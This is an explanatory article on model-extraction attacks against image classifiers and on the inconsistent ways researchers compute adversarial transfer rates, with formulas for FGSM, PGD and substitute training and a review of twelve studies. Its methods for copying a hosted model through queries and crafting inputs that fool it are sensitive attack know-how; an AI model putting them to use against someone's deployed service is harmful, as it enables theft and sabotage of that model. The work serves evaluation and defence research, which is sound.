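# Measuring adversarial transferability when comparing model-extraction attacks

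## Model extraction, adversarial examples and why the two are measured together

A model-extraction attack copies a machine-learning model by sending it inputs and training a second model on the outputs. Many companies sell access to a model, often for a fee per query, but keep its architecture and learned weights on their own servers. A customer might send in an image and get back a label, for example. An attacker who collects enough outputs can train a model that behaves much like the original. Researchers call the original the target model and the copy the substitute model, and many use the term "model stealing" instead of "model extraction".

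In their survey *I Know What You Trained Last Summer*, Oliynyk, Mayer and Rauber (2023) give two reasons for extracting a model. A copy has no fees or daily cap, and the attacker can inspect it to prepare attacks that require knowledge of a model's internals. Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues (2019), in *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks*, call these motives theft and reconnaissance. Theft requires a copy that performs the task well, while reconnaissance requires one that errs on the same inputs as the target. Attackers usually use the second kind of copy to prepare adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly so that a model mislabels them. The transfer rate is the share of these examples that also fool the target, and papers on extraction often report it as one of the scores for the extraction attack.

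### Training the substitute

The attacker first needs inputs, which may come from the same distribution as the target's training data, from other pictures of the same kind of thing, from unrelated pictures, or from a program that generates artificial ones. The attacker sends each input to the target and records the output, which is either a label or a probability for every class. Probabilities carry more information. *Attackers Can Do Better* (Oliynyk, Mayer and Rauber, 2025) reports that every paper in its review that compared the two got a better substitute from probabilities.

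The recorded pairs then serve as an ordinary training set. If $p_k(x)$ is the probability that the target gives to class $k$ on input $x$, and $\hat p_k(x)$ the substitute's, training adjusts the substitute's weights to make the cross-entropy loss small on average:

$$-\sum_k p_k(x)\,\log \hat p_k(x)$$

If the target returns only a label, $p_k(x)$ is 1 for that label and 0 for every other label. The attacker never needs to know the correct label for any input.

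Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016), in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, carried out an early and much-copied version of this against a digit classifier hosted by the company MetaMind. They started with 150 images from the test set of MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, and in a second run with 100 digits that they drew themselves on a laptop trackpad. They chose an architecture suited to images, had the target label the starting set, and trained a first, poor substitute. To get more inputs they used that substitute's own derivatives. For each image $x$ they computed how the substitute's score for the target's label changes with each pixel, took the signs of those derivatives, and added a new image

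$$x + \lambda\,\mathrm{sgn}\!\left(J_F(x)[\tilde O(x)]\right)$$

where $\tilde O(x)$ is the target's label, $J_F$ is the substitute's matrix of derivatives (its Jacobian) and $\lambda$ is a step size, here 0.1. The target labelled the new images, the substitute trained again from scratch, and so on for six rounds. Each round doubles the set, so 100 starting images become 6,400. The point of the method is to spend queries where the output is changing. Random noise had not worked as a source of inputs: substitutes trained on it failed to learn.

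Each query may cost the attacker money, and sending many may attract attention. Researchers comparing attacks therefore usually set a query budget, the maximum number of queries the attacker may send.

### Accuracy and fidelity

Write $f(x)$ for the label that the target gives and $\hat f(x)$ for the substitute's. On a test set of $N$ inputs $x_i$ with correct labels $y_i$,

$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbb{1}\big(\hat f(x_i)=y_i\big), \qquad \text{fidelity} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbb{1}\big(\hat f(x_i)=f(x_i)\big)$$

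The symbol $\mathbb{1}(\cdot)$ is 1 when the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. Accuracy matters most to an attacker who wants to steal a model that does the task well. Fidelity measures how often the extracted model agrees with the target, including on the target's mistakes. It needs no correct labels, so a researcher can compute it on any inputs.

Accuracy and fidelity can differ. Suppose the target and substitute each label 90% of the test set correctly. If they err on the same images and give the same wrong labels, fidelity is 100%. If their errors never overlap, it is 80%. Jagielski and colleagues point out that the two goals conflict when the target makes mistakes, since a faithful copy has to reproduce errors that an accurate one would correct.

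### Crafting adversarial examples: FGSM and PGD

An alteration usually counts as slight if it stays within a perturbation budget, written ε, which caps the change to any single pixel on a scale from 0 to 1. An altered image $x'$ must therefore satisfy $\|x'-x\|_\infty \le \varepsilon$. Digital images commonly store 256 levels of brightness, so researchers often write ε in 255ths. A budget of 8/255 (about 0.03) lets every pixel move by up to eight levels. Budgets of 0.25 or 0.3 are common on MNIST because its digits are close to pure black and white, and people can still read them after changes that large.

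*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) uses a simple linear model to argue that small changes to many pixels can add up to a large change in the output. The model multiplies each pixel value by a weight and adds up the products. If every pixel value shifts by ε in the direction of the sign of its weight, every shift increases the sum. With $n$ pixel values and an average absolute weight of $m$, the sum increases by $\varepsilon m n$. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 values, so at ε = 0.03 the sum increases by about 92 times the average absolute weight. The effects of random noise of the same size would mostly cancel out.

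Neural networks are not linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues argued that they are close enough for the same trick to work, with the gradient of the loss standing in for the weights. The loss $L(\theta, x, y)$ measures how badly a model with parameters θ does on input $x$ with label $y$, and its gradient gives the direction in pixel space in which the model gets worse fastest. The fast gradient sign method, or FGSM, takes one step of size ε along the sign of that gradient:

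$$x' = x + \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sgn}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\big)$$

This is exactly the worst alteration within the budget for logistic regression, but only a guess for a deep network, because the gradient may change substantially within a distance ε of $x$.

Projected gradient descent, or PGD, checks its direction as it goes. It takes many steps of a smaller size α and recomputes the gradient at each new point:

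$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+\mathcal S}\Big(x^t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y)\big)\Big)$$

Here $\mathcal S$ is the set of permitted alterations and Π is the projection, which after each step returns any pixel more than ε from its original value to the nearest permitted value. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points around each of several test images and found that the final losses clustered tightly, with no extreme outliers. They conjectured that no method relying on gradients alone would do much better than PGD. That evidence concerns the model whose gradients PGD follows and doesn't show how the altered image affects another model.

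Both formulas contain $\nabla_x L$, and computing it requires the model's parameters. A customer who sees only labels does not have them, but an attacker who has trained a substitute model has the substitute's parameters and can compute its gradient instead. This is why extraction and adversarial examples are measured together.

### Why examples crafted on the copy may fool the target

Fooling the substitute is easier than fooling the target. When Papernot and colleagues attacked a traffic-sign classifier, FGSM examples with ε = 0.3 fooled their substitutes more than 98% of the time (the white-box success rate) and the target between 64% and 69% of the time.

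Goodfellow and colleagues explain transfer between models by the direction of the alteration. It only has to point broadly the same way as the target's gradient, with a positive dot product, and be large enough. Models trained on the same task tend to arrive at similar weights, so their gradients tend to point broadly the same way. In one test, they crafted examples on a deep network and tested them on two shallow models. On examples that the deep network and the shallow model both misclassified, a nearly linear model picked the deep network's wrong class 84.6% of the time, and a strongly non-linear one did so 54.3% of the time. They took this as support for the linear account, but granted that the account does not cover every case.

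Papernot and colleagues compared the signs of the substitute's gradient with those of the target's, pixel by pixel over the MNIST images, to test whether the two were statistically independent. They clearly were not for any substitute. The test statistic ranged from about 61,000 to 89,000, compared with 596 for a pair of random sign patterns. However, the size of the statistic is a poor guide to transfer. The substitute with the lowest statistic had the highest transfer rate among those they tabulated (75.74%), while the one with the highest statistic had a rate of 61.17%. The test shows that the gradients are related, but not how closely related they must be for an attacker to exploit them.

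*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019) attributes transferability to patterns in the training images that predict the label but that a tiny alteration can flip. Models trained on such data are likely to learn some of the same patterns, and an adversarial example that exploits them will work on every model that relies on them.

If that is right, extraction attacks are harder to score by transfer, because two models can share adversarial examples when neither is a copy of the other. Some of the transfer from a substitute would occur even if the attacker had trained it on public data and never queried the target. Querying the target makes the substitute resemble it more closely. In an extreme case, Jagielski and colleagues recovered the weights of small networks with one hidden layer almost exactly, without relying on ordinary substitute training, and all of the PGD examples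 they crafted on the recovered networks fooled the originals.

### Threat measure and similarity measure

Researchers use the transfer rate for two purposes, and they are easy to run together because the arithmetic looks the same.

One reason to measure transferability is to find out how much having the copy helps someone attack the target. Papernot and colleagues measured it for this reason, and for that purpose the copy's other qualities hardly matter. Their two MetaMind substitutes reached accuracies of 81.20% and 67.00%, against 94.97% for the target, yet at ε = 0.3 the target mislabelled 84.24% and 78.72% of the examples crafted on them. On traffic signs, examples from a substitute with 60.12% accuracy transferred at least as well as those from two with 71.42%. They concluded that accuracy and transfer are not strongly correlated. Three substitutes are thin support for a general claim,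 but the conclusion fits their aim, since the attacker only needs the copy to show a useful direction for changing the input.

The other purpose is to measure similarity: how closely do the two models agree near their decision boundaries, the surfaces in input space where the predicted label changes? Fidelity on ordinary test images can miss this. Most such images are easy, and two models may label nearly all of them alike while drawing the line between shirts and coats in rather different places. Jagielski and colleagues have numbers that suggest how large the gap can be. They trained copies of a clothing classifier under very generous conditions, with the target's own training images. Fidelity was 93.4% on the test set. On FGSM examples crafted on the target it fell to 67.1%, and even copies that shared the target's starting weights and training order reached only 73.6%. (These figures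 are for agreement on labels and are not transfer rates. Two models that both mislabel an image, but differently, disagree here and would usually count as a successful transfer.)

Hwang, Han and colleagues (2022), in *Similarity of Neural Architectures using Adversarial Attack Transferability*, argue explicitly for using transfer as a similarity score. They argue that counting differing predictions on a sparse sample of images gives no information about the space between the images, which adversarial examples probe. If an ideal attack moved each image just past one model's boundary, a failure to transfer would show that the other model's boundary lies somewhere else, and the number of failures over many images would show how often the two boundaries differ by more than ε. No such attack exists, so they used PGD. They applied the score to 69 image classifiers with accuracies between 79% and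 83%, and grouping the models by this score produced ten groups that largely followed their architecture.

Transfer measures only one kind of similarity between models. *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (2023), a survey, lists it among the measures based on the assumption that similar models have similar gradients. In *The Relationship Between Network Similarity and Transferability of Adversarial Attacks*, Klause and Bunzel (2025) compared transfer with a score for how similarly the internal layers of two networks respond to the same images. They found a complex relationship. A regression model could predict transfer success with over 90% accuracy for some attacks, but the results varied across subsets of the data.

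The two purposes also call for different settings. Someone measuring a threat should use the strongest technique available and the largest ε that would escape notice, because a real attacker would. When measuring similarity, ε determines how finely the test can distinguish between copies. If ε is too large, perturbations can cross almost any decision boundary, so good and bad copies get similar scores.

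On a fixed test set, a substitute has one accuracy score and one fidelity score for a given target. Its transfer rate also depends on the crafting technique, the step size and number of steps, the perturbation budget, and which of several competing rules is used to decide which examples count. In *I Stolenly Swear That I Am Up to (No) Good*, a study of how researchers evaluate extraction attacks, Oliynyk, Mayer and colleagues (2025) found no agreed way of choosing these settings and no consistency in the published choices. They also warn that such settings may affect the score more than the extraction method does. Larger perturbations, for example, generally transfer more easily. An attack with a transfer rate of 60% in one paper may therefore have produced a better copy than an attack with a rate of 80% in another.

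## What a transfer rate counts

Two researchers can send the same adversarial examples to the same target and still report different transfer rates, because they count differently. The word "transferability" also has two meanings. Oliynyk and colleagues use it for the transfer of adversarial examples. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses*, use it for how well the copy performs on related tasks or datasets that the target was not built for. For example, someone who had copied a classifier of handwritten digits might test the copy on photographed house numbers. That test involves no adversarial examples, and a copy could do well on one kind of transferability and badly on the other.

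### One experiment, six rates

This invented example shows how much an adversarial transfer rate can change with the calculation alone. A researcher alters 1,000 test images that the substitute had labelled correctly. The substitute mislabels 600 of the altered images and labels the other 400 correctly. The researcher then sends all 1,000 to the target, which mislabels 300 of the 600 and 60 of the 400. The target had mislabelled only 80 of the 1,000 original images, and all 80 are among the 360 it mislabels now. The group of 600 contains 50 of those 80, and the group of 400 contains the other 30.

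| What the researcher divides | Calculation | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Target errors, by all images | 360 / 1,000 | 36% |
| Images that fooled both models, by all images | 300 / 1,000 | 30% |
| Images that fooled both models, by images that fooled the substitute | 300 / 600 | 50% |
| New target errors, by images the target first got right | 280 / 920 | 30.4% |
| New target errors among images that fooled the substitute, by images that fooled the substitute and that the target first got right | 250 / 550 | 45.5% |
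| Images for which "if it fooled the substitute, it fooled the target" is true, by all images | 700 / 1,000 | 70% |

Nothing about the two models or the altered images differs between the rows.

### Examples that fail on the substitute

The largest disagreement is over whether to count the 400 images that did not fool the substitute. *A Survey on Transferability of Adversarial Examples Across Deep Neural Networks* (Gu, Jia and colleagues, 2023) leaves such images out. It describes the fooling rate as the most popular measure and defines it as $Q/P$, where $P$ is the number of examples that fool the source model and $Q$ is the number of those that also fool the target. The source model is the one used to craft the examples, which in an extraction study is the substitute. This definition gives 50% in the example. However, the survey's glossary defines the fooling rate as the percentage of images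 that the target misclassifies, which would give 36%.

Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, keep the failures in. With $f$ for the target, $x_i'$ for an altered image, $y_i$ for its correct label and $\mathcal A$ for the set of adversarial examples, their attack success rate is

$$\text{ASR} = \frac{1}{|\mathcal A|}\sum_{x_i'\in\mathcal A}\mathbb{1}\big(f(x_i')\neq y_i\big)$$

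The paper's results show that $\mathcal A$ includes examples that failed to fool the model they were crafted on, which the formula leaves unclear. FGSM examples crafted on ResNet-50, an image classifier, fooled ResNet-50 itself 49.2% of the time and VGG-16, another classifier, 54.6% of the time. On a set of 1,000 images, at least 54 must therefore have fooled VGG-16 but not ResNet-50. The $Q/P$ rule would exclude those images from the count.

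Each rule describes a different attacker, as Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) explained in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*. One attacker checks every altered image on the source model and sends the target only those that worked there. Each image this attacker sends has a 50% chance of succeeding. Another attacker alters every available image and sends them all, and 36% succeed. An attacker who has extracted a substitute can run the check without querying the target, so the filtered rate is often the more realistic measure of a threat, but it doesn't measure how many images pass the check.

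Kurakin and colleagues also reported both rates for the same models, which allows a rare comparison on real data. They used two Inception v3 photograph classifiers, trained separately from different random starting weights, so neither was extracted from the other. They altered 1,000 images with ε = 16/255. Their techniques included FGSM, the basic iterative method and the least-likely-class method. The basic iterative method repeats FGSM in small steps, much like PGD, while the least-likely-class method takes small steps towards the label to which the source model assigns the lowest probability.

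| Technique | Source model's error rate on all altered images | Target's error rate on all altered images | Target's error rate on examples that newly fooled the source |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 65% | 52% | 56% |
| Basic iterative | 78% | 51% | 46% |
| Least-likely class | 100% | 32% | 13% |

The techniques rank in the same order under both rules, but the gaps between them differ. FGSM's transfer rate is ten points higher than the basic iterative method's on the filtered examples and one point higher on all images. FGSM transfers more than four times as often as the least-likely-class method on the filtered examples, but less than twice as often on all images.

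Filtering makes extraction attacks harder to compare, because the set of test images then depends on the substitute. Suppose 900 of 1,000 examples fool substitute A and 450 of those also fool the target, while 300 fool substitute B and 210 of those also fool the target. B has the higher filtered rate, 70% against 50%, but A produces more than twice as many examples that fool the target. B's 300 may simply be the images that are easiest to push across any model's decision boundary.

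Dividing the number of images that fooled both models by the total number of images does not solve this, because the result is the white-box success rate multiplied by the filtered rate. In the first example, 30% is 60% times 50%. A researcher who crafted the adversarial examples more carefully could raise this figure even if the successful ones transferred no better. *Toward Reliable Machine Unlearning* (Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny, 2025) defines the rate as a conditional probability because the joint probability also depends on how accurate the two models are and how often the attack works on the source.

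The formula that Oliynyk and colleagues give needs some care. It scores each of $N$ examples 1 if an implication holds and 0 if it does not, and averages the scores:

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbb{1}\big(S_i\implies T_i\big)$$

Here $S_i$ is the statement that the alteration changed the substitute's answer, $\hat f(x_i')\neq\hat f(x_i)$, and $T_i$ should be the matching statement about the target, $f(x_i')\neq f(x_i)$. The printed $T_i$ is almost certainly a misprint, because it compares the target's answer on the altered image with itself and so is never true.

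The arrow in the formula can also cause errors. In logic, "P implies Q" is true whenever P is false, so an example that fails to fool the substitute scores 1. Counting the 400 failures along with the 300 images that fooled both models gives the 70% in the table. (This treats all 300 target errors as changed answers. If the 50 old errors among them kept their old labels, the figure would be 65%.) If no example fooled the substitute, the rate would be 100%. Oliynyk and colleagues avoid this problem by defining $x_i'$ as an example that already fools the substitute, so the left-hand side is always true and the score depends only on the target. Code that implements the formula without this definition will produce a much higher rate.

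### Errors the target was already making

The corrected formula differs from that of Wang, Ge and colleagues in another way. They compare the target's answer with the correct label, while Oliynyk and colleagues' formula compares it with the target's own answer on the unaltered image. (Their wording, that the example should fool the target "into predicting the wrong class", fits the first comparison better.)

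The two comparisons differ only on images that the target misclassified before they were altered. If the target gives the altered image the same wrong label, the example counts as a success against the correct label and a failure against the earlier answer. If the alteration changes the target's answer to the correct label, the reverse is true. In the invented example, the rate over all images is 36% against the correct label. Against the earlier answer, it is 28% if all 80 old errors kept their labels and 36% if they all changed to a new wrong label.

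Comparing with the target's earlier answer is practical because, like measuring fidelity, it requires no correct labels. It also suits an attacker who wants to change the target's answer, whether or not that answer was right. Someone interested in the harm to the target's users would want correct labels.

Errors that the target already made on unaltered images can account for a large part of a published transfer rate. In the experiment by Kurakin and colleagues, the least-likely-class method had a rate of 32% on all images, or about 320 errors per 1,000. A standard Inception v3 labelled about 78% of unaltered test images correctly, so at most about 780 images can have newly fooled the source. The rate on newly fooled images was 13%, which gives at most about 100 errors. Nearly all of the other 220 or so were on images that the source had mislabelled before any alteration, because the method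 fooled the source almost every time. The target had the same design and training data, so it had probably mislabelled most of those images too. If so, the attack did not cause around two thirds of the errors counted in the 32%.

The results of Wang, Ge and colleagues contain a similar hint. On VGG-16, single-step FGSM scored 54.6% and its many-step version 36.5%. On a target trained on adversarial examples to make it resistant, the two attacks scored 40.0% and 39.7%. One would expect the rates to differ this little between attacks if that target was already mislabelling many of the original images.

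One remedy is to remove such images beforehand. Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*, test on what they call a clean-correct subset, which contains an image only if every system under comparison labels it correctly before the attack. For one target and one substitute, that is

$$\mathcal D = \{(x_i, y_i) : f(x_i) = \hat f(x_i) = y_i\}$$

Their untargeted rate is then the share of $\mathcal D$ that the target mislabels after the alteration:

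$$\text{ASR}^{\text{untargeted}} = \frac{1}{|\mathcal D|}\sum_{(x_i,y_i)\in\mathcal D}\mathbb{1}\big(f(x_i')\neq y_i\big)$$

On this subset, the target's earlier answer is the correct label, so there is no need to choose between them. In the invented example, the subset has 920 images and the rate is 30.4%. The denominator still includes altered images that failed to fool the substitute, so this rate suits an attacker who alters every image, but it doesn't credit the attack for errors the target was already making.

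Applying both restrictions gives 45.5%. *Towards Understanding Adversarial Transferability in Federated Learning* (2023), a paper on models that many parties train together without pooling their data, uses a rate of this kind. It takes the images that the source model labelled correctly before the alteration and wrongly after it, and counts the share that also become adversarial examples for the target. The paper presents this transfer rate as new, although Kurakin and colleagues had reported a very similar one seven years earlier, with a filter that checked the source model's original prediction but not the target's. The paper also uses a "transfer accuracy", the share of all altered images that the target labels correctly, which would be 64% in the invented example.

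The transfer rate with both restrictions is the most suitable version for measuring similarity. It includes only images that crossed the substitute's boundary and started on the correct side of the target's, because other images don't test whether the two boundaries lie in the same place. However, different substitutes may still be evaluated on different images.

A clean-correct subset also has drawbacks. It shrinks with every model added to the comparison, and an inaccurate substitute shrinks it most. Including Papernot and colleagues' weaker MetaMind substitute, which is 67.00% accurate, would remove at least 33% of the test images. The remaining images are probably the easier ones. Using a separate subset for each extraction attack keeps more images, but the attacks are then no longer tested on the same ones.

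### Which wrong label

An untargeted example succeeds if the target gives any wrong label. A targeted example succeeds only if the target gives a particular wrong label $y_i^{\text{tar}}$, which the attacker chose in advance. Wang, Zheng and colleagues write the targeted rate as

$$\text{ASR}^{\text{targeted}} = \frac{1}{|\mathcal D|}\sum_{(x_i,y_i)\in\mathcal D}\mathbb{1}\big(f(x_i')= y_i^{\text{tar}}\big)$$

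The targeted rate is usually far lower than the untargeted rate. It is the relevant measure when an attacker wants a specific error, such as making a classifier read a stop sign as a speed limit sign, whereas the untargeted rate is enough when the attacker wants any misclassification.

Failures on the substitute raise the same problem here as before. Gu and colleagues count a targeted example only if the source model labelled the original correctly and gave the chosen wrong label after the alteration. *Transferable Perturbations of Deep Feature Distributions* (2020) reports four figures for each attack: the target's plain error rate, its rate of giving the chosen label, and a filtered version of each. Readers can then see how much the filter matters, which they couldn't see from a single percentage.

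Researchers also decide separately how to craft an example and how to score it. The least-likely-class method steers each image towards one chosen label, but Kurakin and colleagues counted any misclassification by the target model as a success. Their 13% is therefore an untargeted score for examples crafted with a targeted method.

Some researchers let the attack produce any wrong label but then check whether both models gave the same one. Goodfellow and colleagues did this when they measured how often a shallow model picked the deep network's wrong class. Suppose that in the invented example the two models agree on the wrong label for 180 of the 300 images that fooled both. Counting only those 180 lowers the filtered rate from 50% to 30%. The stricter rate doesn't matter to an attacker who wants any error, but it is informative about similarity, since two models that make the same mistake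 have more in common than two that make different ones. Requiring the same wrong label is demanding with a thousand classes but adds nothing with two, because then only one wrong label is possible.

On datasets with many classes, researchers may also report a "top-5" rate, which counts the target as wrong only if the correct label is missing from its five highest-ranked guesses. In the experiment by Kurakin and colleagues, switching to the top-5 rule lowered the filtered rate only from 56% to 50% for FGSM, but from 46% to 15% for the basic iterative method. Many of the iterative method's examples had evidently moved the correct label out of first place but not out of the top five. Gu and colleagues describe a direct measure of this effect, the rank of the correct label after the attack.

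### Allowing for how hard the target is to fool

A low transfer rate may mean that the examples do not suit the target, or that the target resists almost everything. To separate the two, Wang, Zheng and colleagues divide the transfer rate by the target's own white-box success rate, which they get by crafting examples directly on the target:

$$\text{normalised rate} = \frac{\text{transfer rate from the source to the target}}{\text{white-box success rate on the target}}$$

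They report it only where the denominator, which comes from the target, is not zero. The filtered rate discussed above is a different correction because it divides by the number of successes on the substitute.

They tested systems that answer questions about pictures, which shared a language model and differed only in the component that processes the image. Examples crafted on a system with a component called FARE fooled one with a component called SimCLIP only 11.6% of the time, but examples crafted on the SimCLIP system itself succeeded only 12.8% of the time. Dividing the first rate by the second gives a normalised rate of about 91%, so the transferred examples worked nearly as well as those crafted on the target system.

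Normalising by the white-box rate can also shrink differences between targets. PGD examples crafted on the image classifier Swin-B fooled ViT-B 13.6% of the time and ConvNeXt-B 2.2% of the time, about a sixfold gap. All three classifiers had been trained to resist such examples. The white-box rates were 42.0% on ViT-B and 14.2% on ConvNeXt-B, so the normalised rates are about 32% and 15%, about a twofold gap.

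Normalising can mislead when comparing crafting techniques. Wang, Zheng and colleagues also tried OPS, a technique designed to transfer well, on the same pair of models. It fooled ViT-B 13.8% of the time, about as often as PGD (13.6%). But OPS was much weaker when aimed directly at ViT-B, with a white-box rate of 17.4%, which is why its normalised rate is about 79%, against PGD's 32%.

Gu and colleagues describe a related ratio, proposed by Liang and colleagues in 2021, that uses the target's output scores instead of counting errors. It divides the change in those scores caused by an alteration crafted on another model by the change caused by one crafted on the target itself. An example that moves the target most of the way to a wrong answer therefore gets partial credit, whereas every rate above would give it none.

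When comparing extraction attacks, the normalised rate is useful mainly across different targets. If two attacks copy the same target and the researcher uses the same images, technique and ε for both, the denominator is identical, so dividing by it cannot change which attack ranks higher. If one study copied an easily fooled digit classifier and another copied a resistant photograph classifier, dividing removes some of the difference between the targets. Calculating the normalised rate requires the target's gradients, which researchers have if they trained the target but not if they are testing a company's hosted model.

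## What published extraction studies chose to measure

Most researchers who extract image classifiers do not report a transfer rate. The evidence comes from *I Stolenly Swear That I Am Up to (No) Good*, an August 2025 review by Oliynyk and colleagues. They gathered 97 papers that introduce a way of copying a model's behaviour and kept the 47 about attacks on image classifiers, because they found the work on text, graphs and other data too scattered to support general conclusions. They do not say how they searched.

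The review also left out papers that train a copy only to craft adversarial examples on it and that report only transfer. These papers have a different purpose from the rest, and many give no accuracy or fidelity figures to compare. Excluding them is reasonable for a review of extraction, but the 47 papers therefore underrepresent the researchers who care most about transfer.

For each paper, Oliynyk and colleagues recorded what the attacker knows, how many queries the attacker may send and which scores the paper reports. They usually had to infer the attacker's knowledge from the experiments, because few papers state it and some state one set of assumptions but test another. Several classifications were judgement calls, and Oliynyk and colleagues accept that others would be defensible. For example, if a researcher trains the target on half of a dataset and the substitute on the other half,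 they counted the attacker as having the target's original data, although one could argue that only the target's half counts as original.

None of the three scores (accuracy, fidelity and transfer rate) appears in all 47 papers in the August review. An earlier paper from the same group, *Attackers Can Do Better* (Oliynyk et al., March 2025), lists whether each of 44 extraction papers used accuracy, fidelity or both. Accuracy appears in 38 of them and fidelity in 18, but only 12 report both. The 26 papers that report only accuracy therefore share neither score with the 6 that report only fidelity. Transfer scores are rarer still. The August review lists them for 12 of its 47 papers, about a quarter.

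### The twelve papers that report transfer

In four of the twelve studies, the attacker has images similar to the target's training images. These are the attack by Papernot and colleagues; *Query-Efficient Black-Box Attack by Active Learning* by Pengcheng, Yi and Zhang (2018); *PRADA* by Juuti, Szyller and colleagues (2019); and *DRMI* by He, Meng and colleagues (2021). In four others, the attacker queries the target with unrelated images: *ActiveThief* by Pal, Gupta and colleagues (2020); *Black-Box Dissector* by Wang, Li and colleagues (2021); *Careful What You Wish For* by Khaled (2022); and *Army of Thieves* by Jindal, Goyal and colleagues (2023).

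Three papers train the substitute without real images: *ES Attack* by Yuan, Ding and colleagues (2022), *Towards Efficient Data Free Black-box Adversarial Attack* by Zhang, Li and colleagues (2022), and *Dual Student Networks for Data-Free Model Stealing* by Beetham, Kardan and colleagues (2023). The remaining paper, *Extracting Cloud-Based Model with Prior Knowledge* by Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2023), tries several kinds of real images.

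The table gives the settings that Oliynyk and colleagues found in each paper.

| Study | Crafting technique | Maximum perturbation |
|---|---|---|
| Beetham and colleagues | FGSM, PGD | 0.01 |
| Jindal and colleagues | PGD | 0.03 |
| *Black-Box Dissector* | PGD | 0.03 |
| Khaled | FGSM, PGD | 0.03, 0.05, 0.10, 0.15 |
| Zhao, Chen and colleagues | FGSM | seven values from 0.03 to 0.24 |
| Zhang, Li and colleagues | FGSM, basic iterative, PGD | 0.03, 0.13 |
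| *ES Attack* | PGD | 0.03, 0.3 |
| Papernot and colleagues | FGSM and a technique of their own | eight values from 0.05 to 0.90 |
| Pengcheng, Yi and Zhang | FGSM | 0.2 |
| *ActiveThief* | FGSM | 0.25 |
| *PRADA* | FGSM | 0.25 |
| *DRMI* | PGD | 0.5 |

The largest value is 90 times the smallest, but the choices partly follow the dataset. Six of the seven papers that use values of 0.2 or above attacked classifiers of MNIST digits, for which large budgets are customary. The seventh, by Zhao, Chen and colleagues, went up to 0.24 on traffic signs and colour photographs. At the low end, five papers used PGD with a maximum of 0.03, and all five included targets trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. Beetham and colleagues call 8/255, which is about 0.03, the "standard" value.

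The technique also varies with publication date. The four papers published before 2021 all used FGSM. Of the eight published since, all but the one by Zhao, Chen and colleagues used PGD.

### Whether the numbers share a scale

A maximum perturbation means little without a norm (the rule for measuring the size of an alteration) and a pixel scale, and the review's table gives neither. The table lists 0.5 for *DRMI*. If that is the largest change to any pixel value on a scale from 0 to 1, an attacker could turn any picture into uniform grey. But some researchers measure the whole alteration by its Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. A length of 0.5 spread evenly over the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image would change each by only about 0.009, less than the smallest budget in the table. Some programs also rescale pixels to run from −1 to 1, and a change of 0.03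 on that scale is only 0.015 on the usual scale from 0 to 1.

Three of the original papers use compatible scales. *Black-Box Dissector* defines pixel values from 0 to 1 and caps the change to any pixel at 8/255. Jindal and colleagues adopt the same cap and cite that paper as their precedent. The 0.01 for Beetham and colleagues is a rounded 3/255. They use it with FGSM, which normally changes every pixel by the same amount, so it is almost certainly a per-pixel cap too. The caps of 3/255 and 8/255 therefore differ by a factor of 2.7. Papernot and colleagues' ε for FGSM is also on this scale, but their other technique changes a few pixels heavily instead of all pixels slightly, so a per-pixel cap describes it poorly.

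Even a shared technique, norm and cap may not make transfer rates comparable. Jindal et al. and *Black-Box Dissector* both copied ResNet-34 classifiers for CIFAR-10, using labels alone and up to 30,000 queries. This is probably the closest match among the twelve, and Jindal et al. took their rivals' transfer rates directly from the earlier paper. But the two teams trained separate targets, with accuracies of 92.18% and 91.56%. They also describe the score differently. *Black-Box Dissector* reports an attack success rate, whereas Jindal et al. count the failures that target and substitute share. Neither description specifies which examples belong in the denominator.

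### Twenty-four kinds of attacker

Oliynyk and colleagues argue that even accuracy and fidelity should be compared only between attacks that assume the same knowledge. Jindal and colleagues' attacker sends at most 30,000 images, chosen from over a million real photographs. Beetham and colleagues' attacker has no photographs, so it generates artificial images and sends 20 million queries to copy a CIFAR-10 classifier. Giving the second attacker real photographs would remove the difficulty its method was designed to overcome, so a higher score for the first attack would not show that it is the better method.

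The review sorts attacks by three kinds of knowledge:

- **Data.** Images from the target's training distribution, related images, mostly unrelated images, or no real images for training the substitute.
- **Outputs.** Labels, probabilities, or an explanation such as a map of the pixels that most influenced the answer. Gradients count as explanations here.
- **Architecture.** The same for substitute and target, or different.

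Four kinds of data, three kinds of output and two architecture settings give 24 categories. A paper that tests several settings appears in several categories, and one that leaves out a detail appears in every category it might belong to.

At most 11 of the 47 papers fall into the largest category, in which the attacker has unrelated images, sees only labels and uses a different architecture. The count is uncertain because two of the papers do not make clear whether the architectures differ. A quarter of the categories are empty, and more than half hold three papers or fewer. No paper in the review combines explanations with real images, related or unrelated.

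Oliynyk and colleagues say that attacks in the same category are comparable, but for published scores, a shared category is better read as a minimum condition. Attacks in the same category can still differ in dataset, target architecture and number of queries, and the 47 papers used more than 20 datasets to train their targets. The categories also leave out whether a model started from pre-trained weights, meaning weights already trained on another dataset, which can give the attacker a considerable advantage. Oliynyk and colleagues wanted to include this but could not, because 29 papers do not report how the substitute started and 40 do not report how the target did.

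### Does the crafting technique matter more than the extraction method?

Oliynyk and colleagues warn that crafting choices may affect the score more than the extraction method does. They base this on the spread of settings in their table and on the tendency of larger perturbations to transfer more easily, but they do not test it. The table contains no transfer rates, and adding them would not have settled the question, because the papers also differ in targets, data, queries and counting rules.

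A literature review can show that researchers measured transfer in different ways, and how often. To find out how much those differences change the score, someone has to craft adversarial examples on the same substitute models with different techniques and compare the results.

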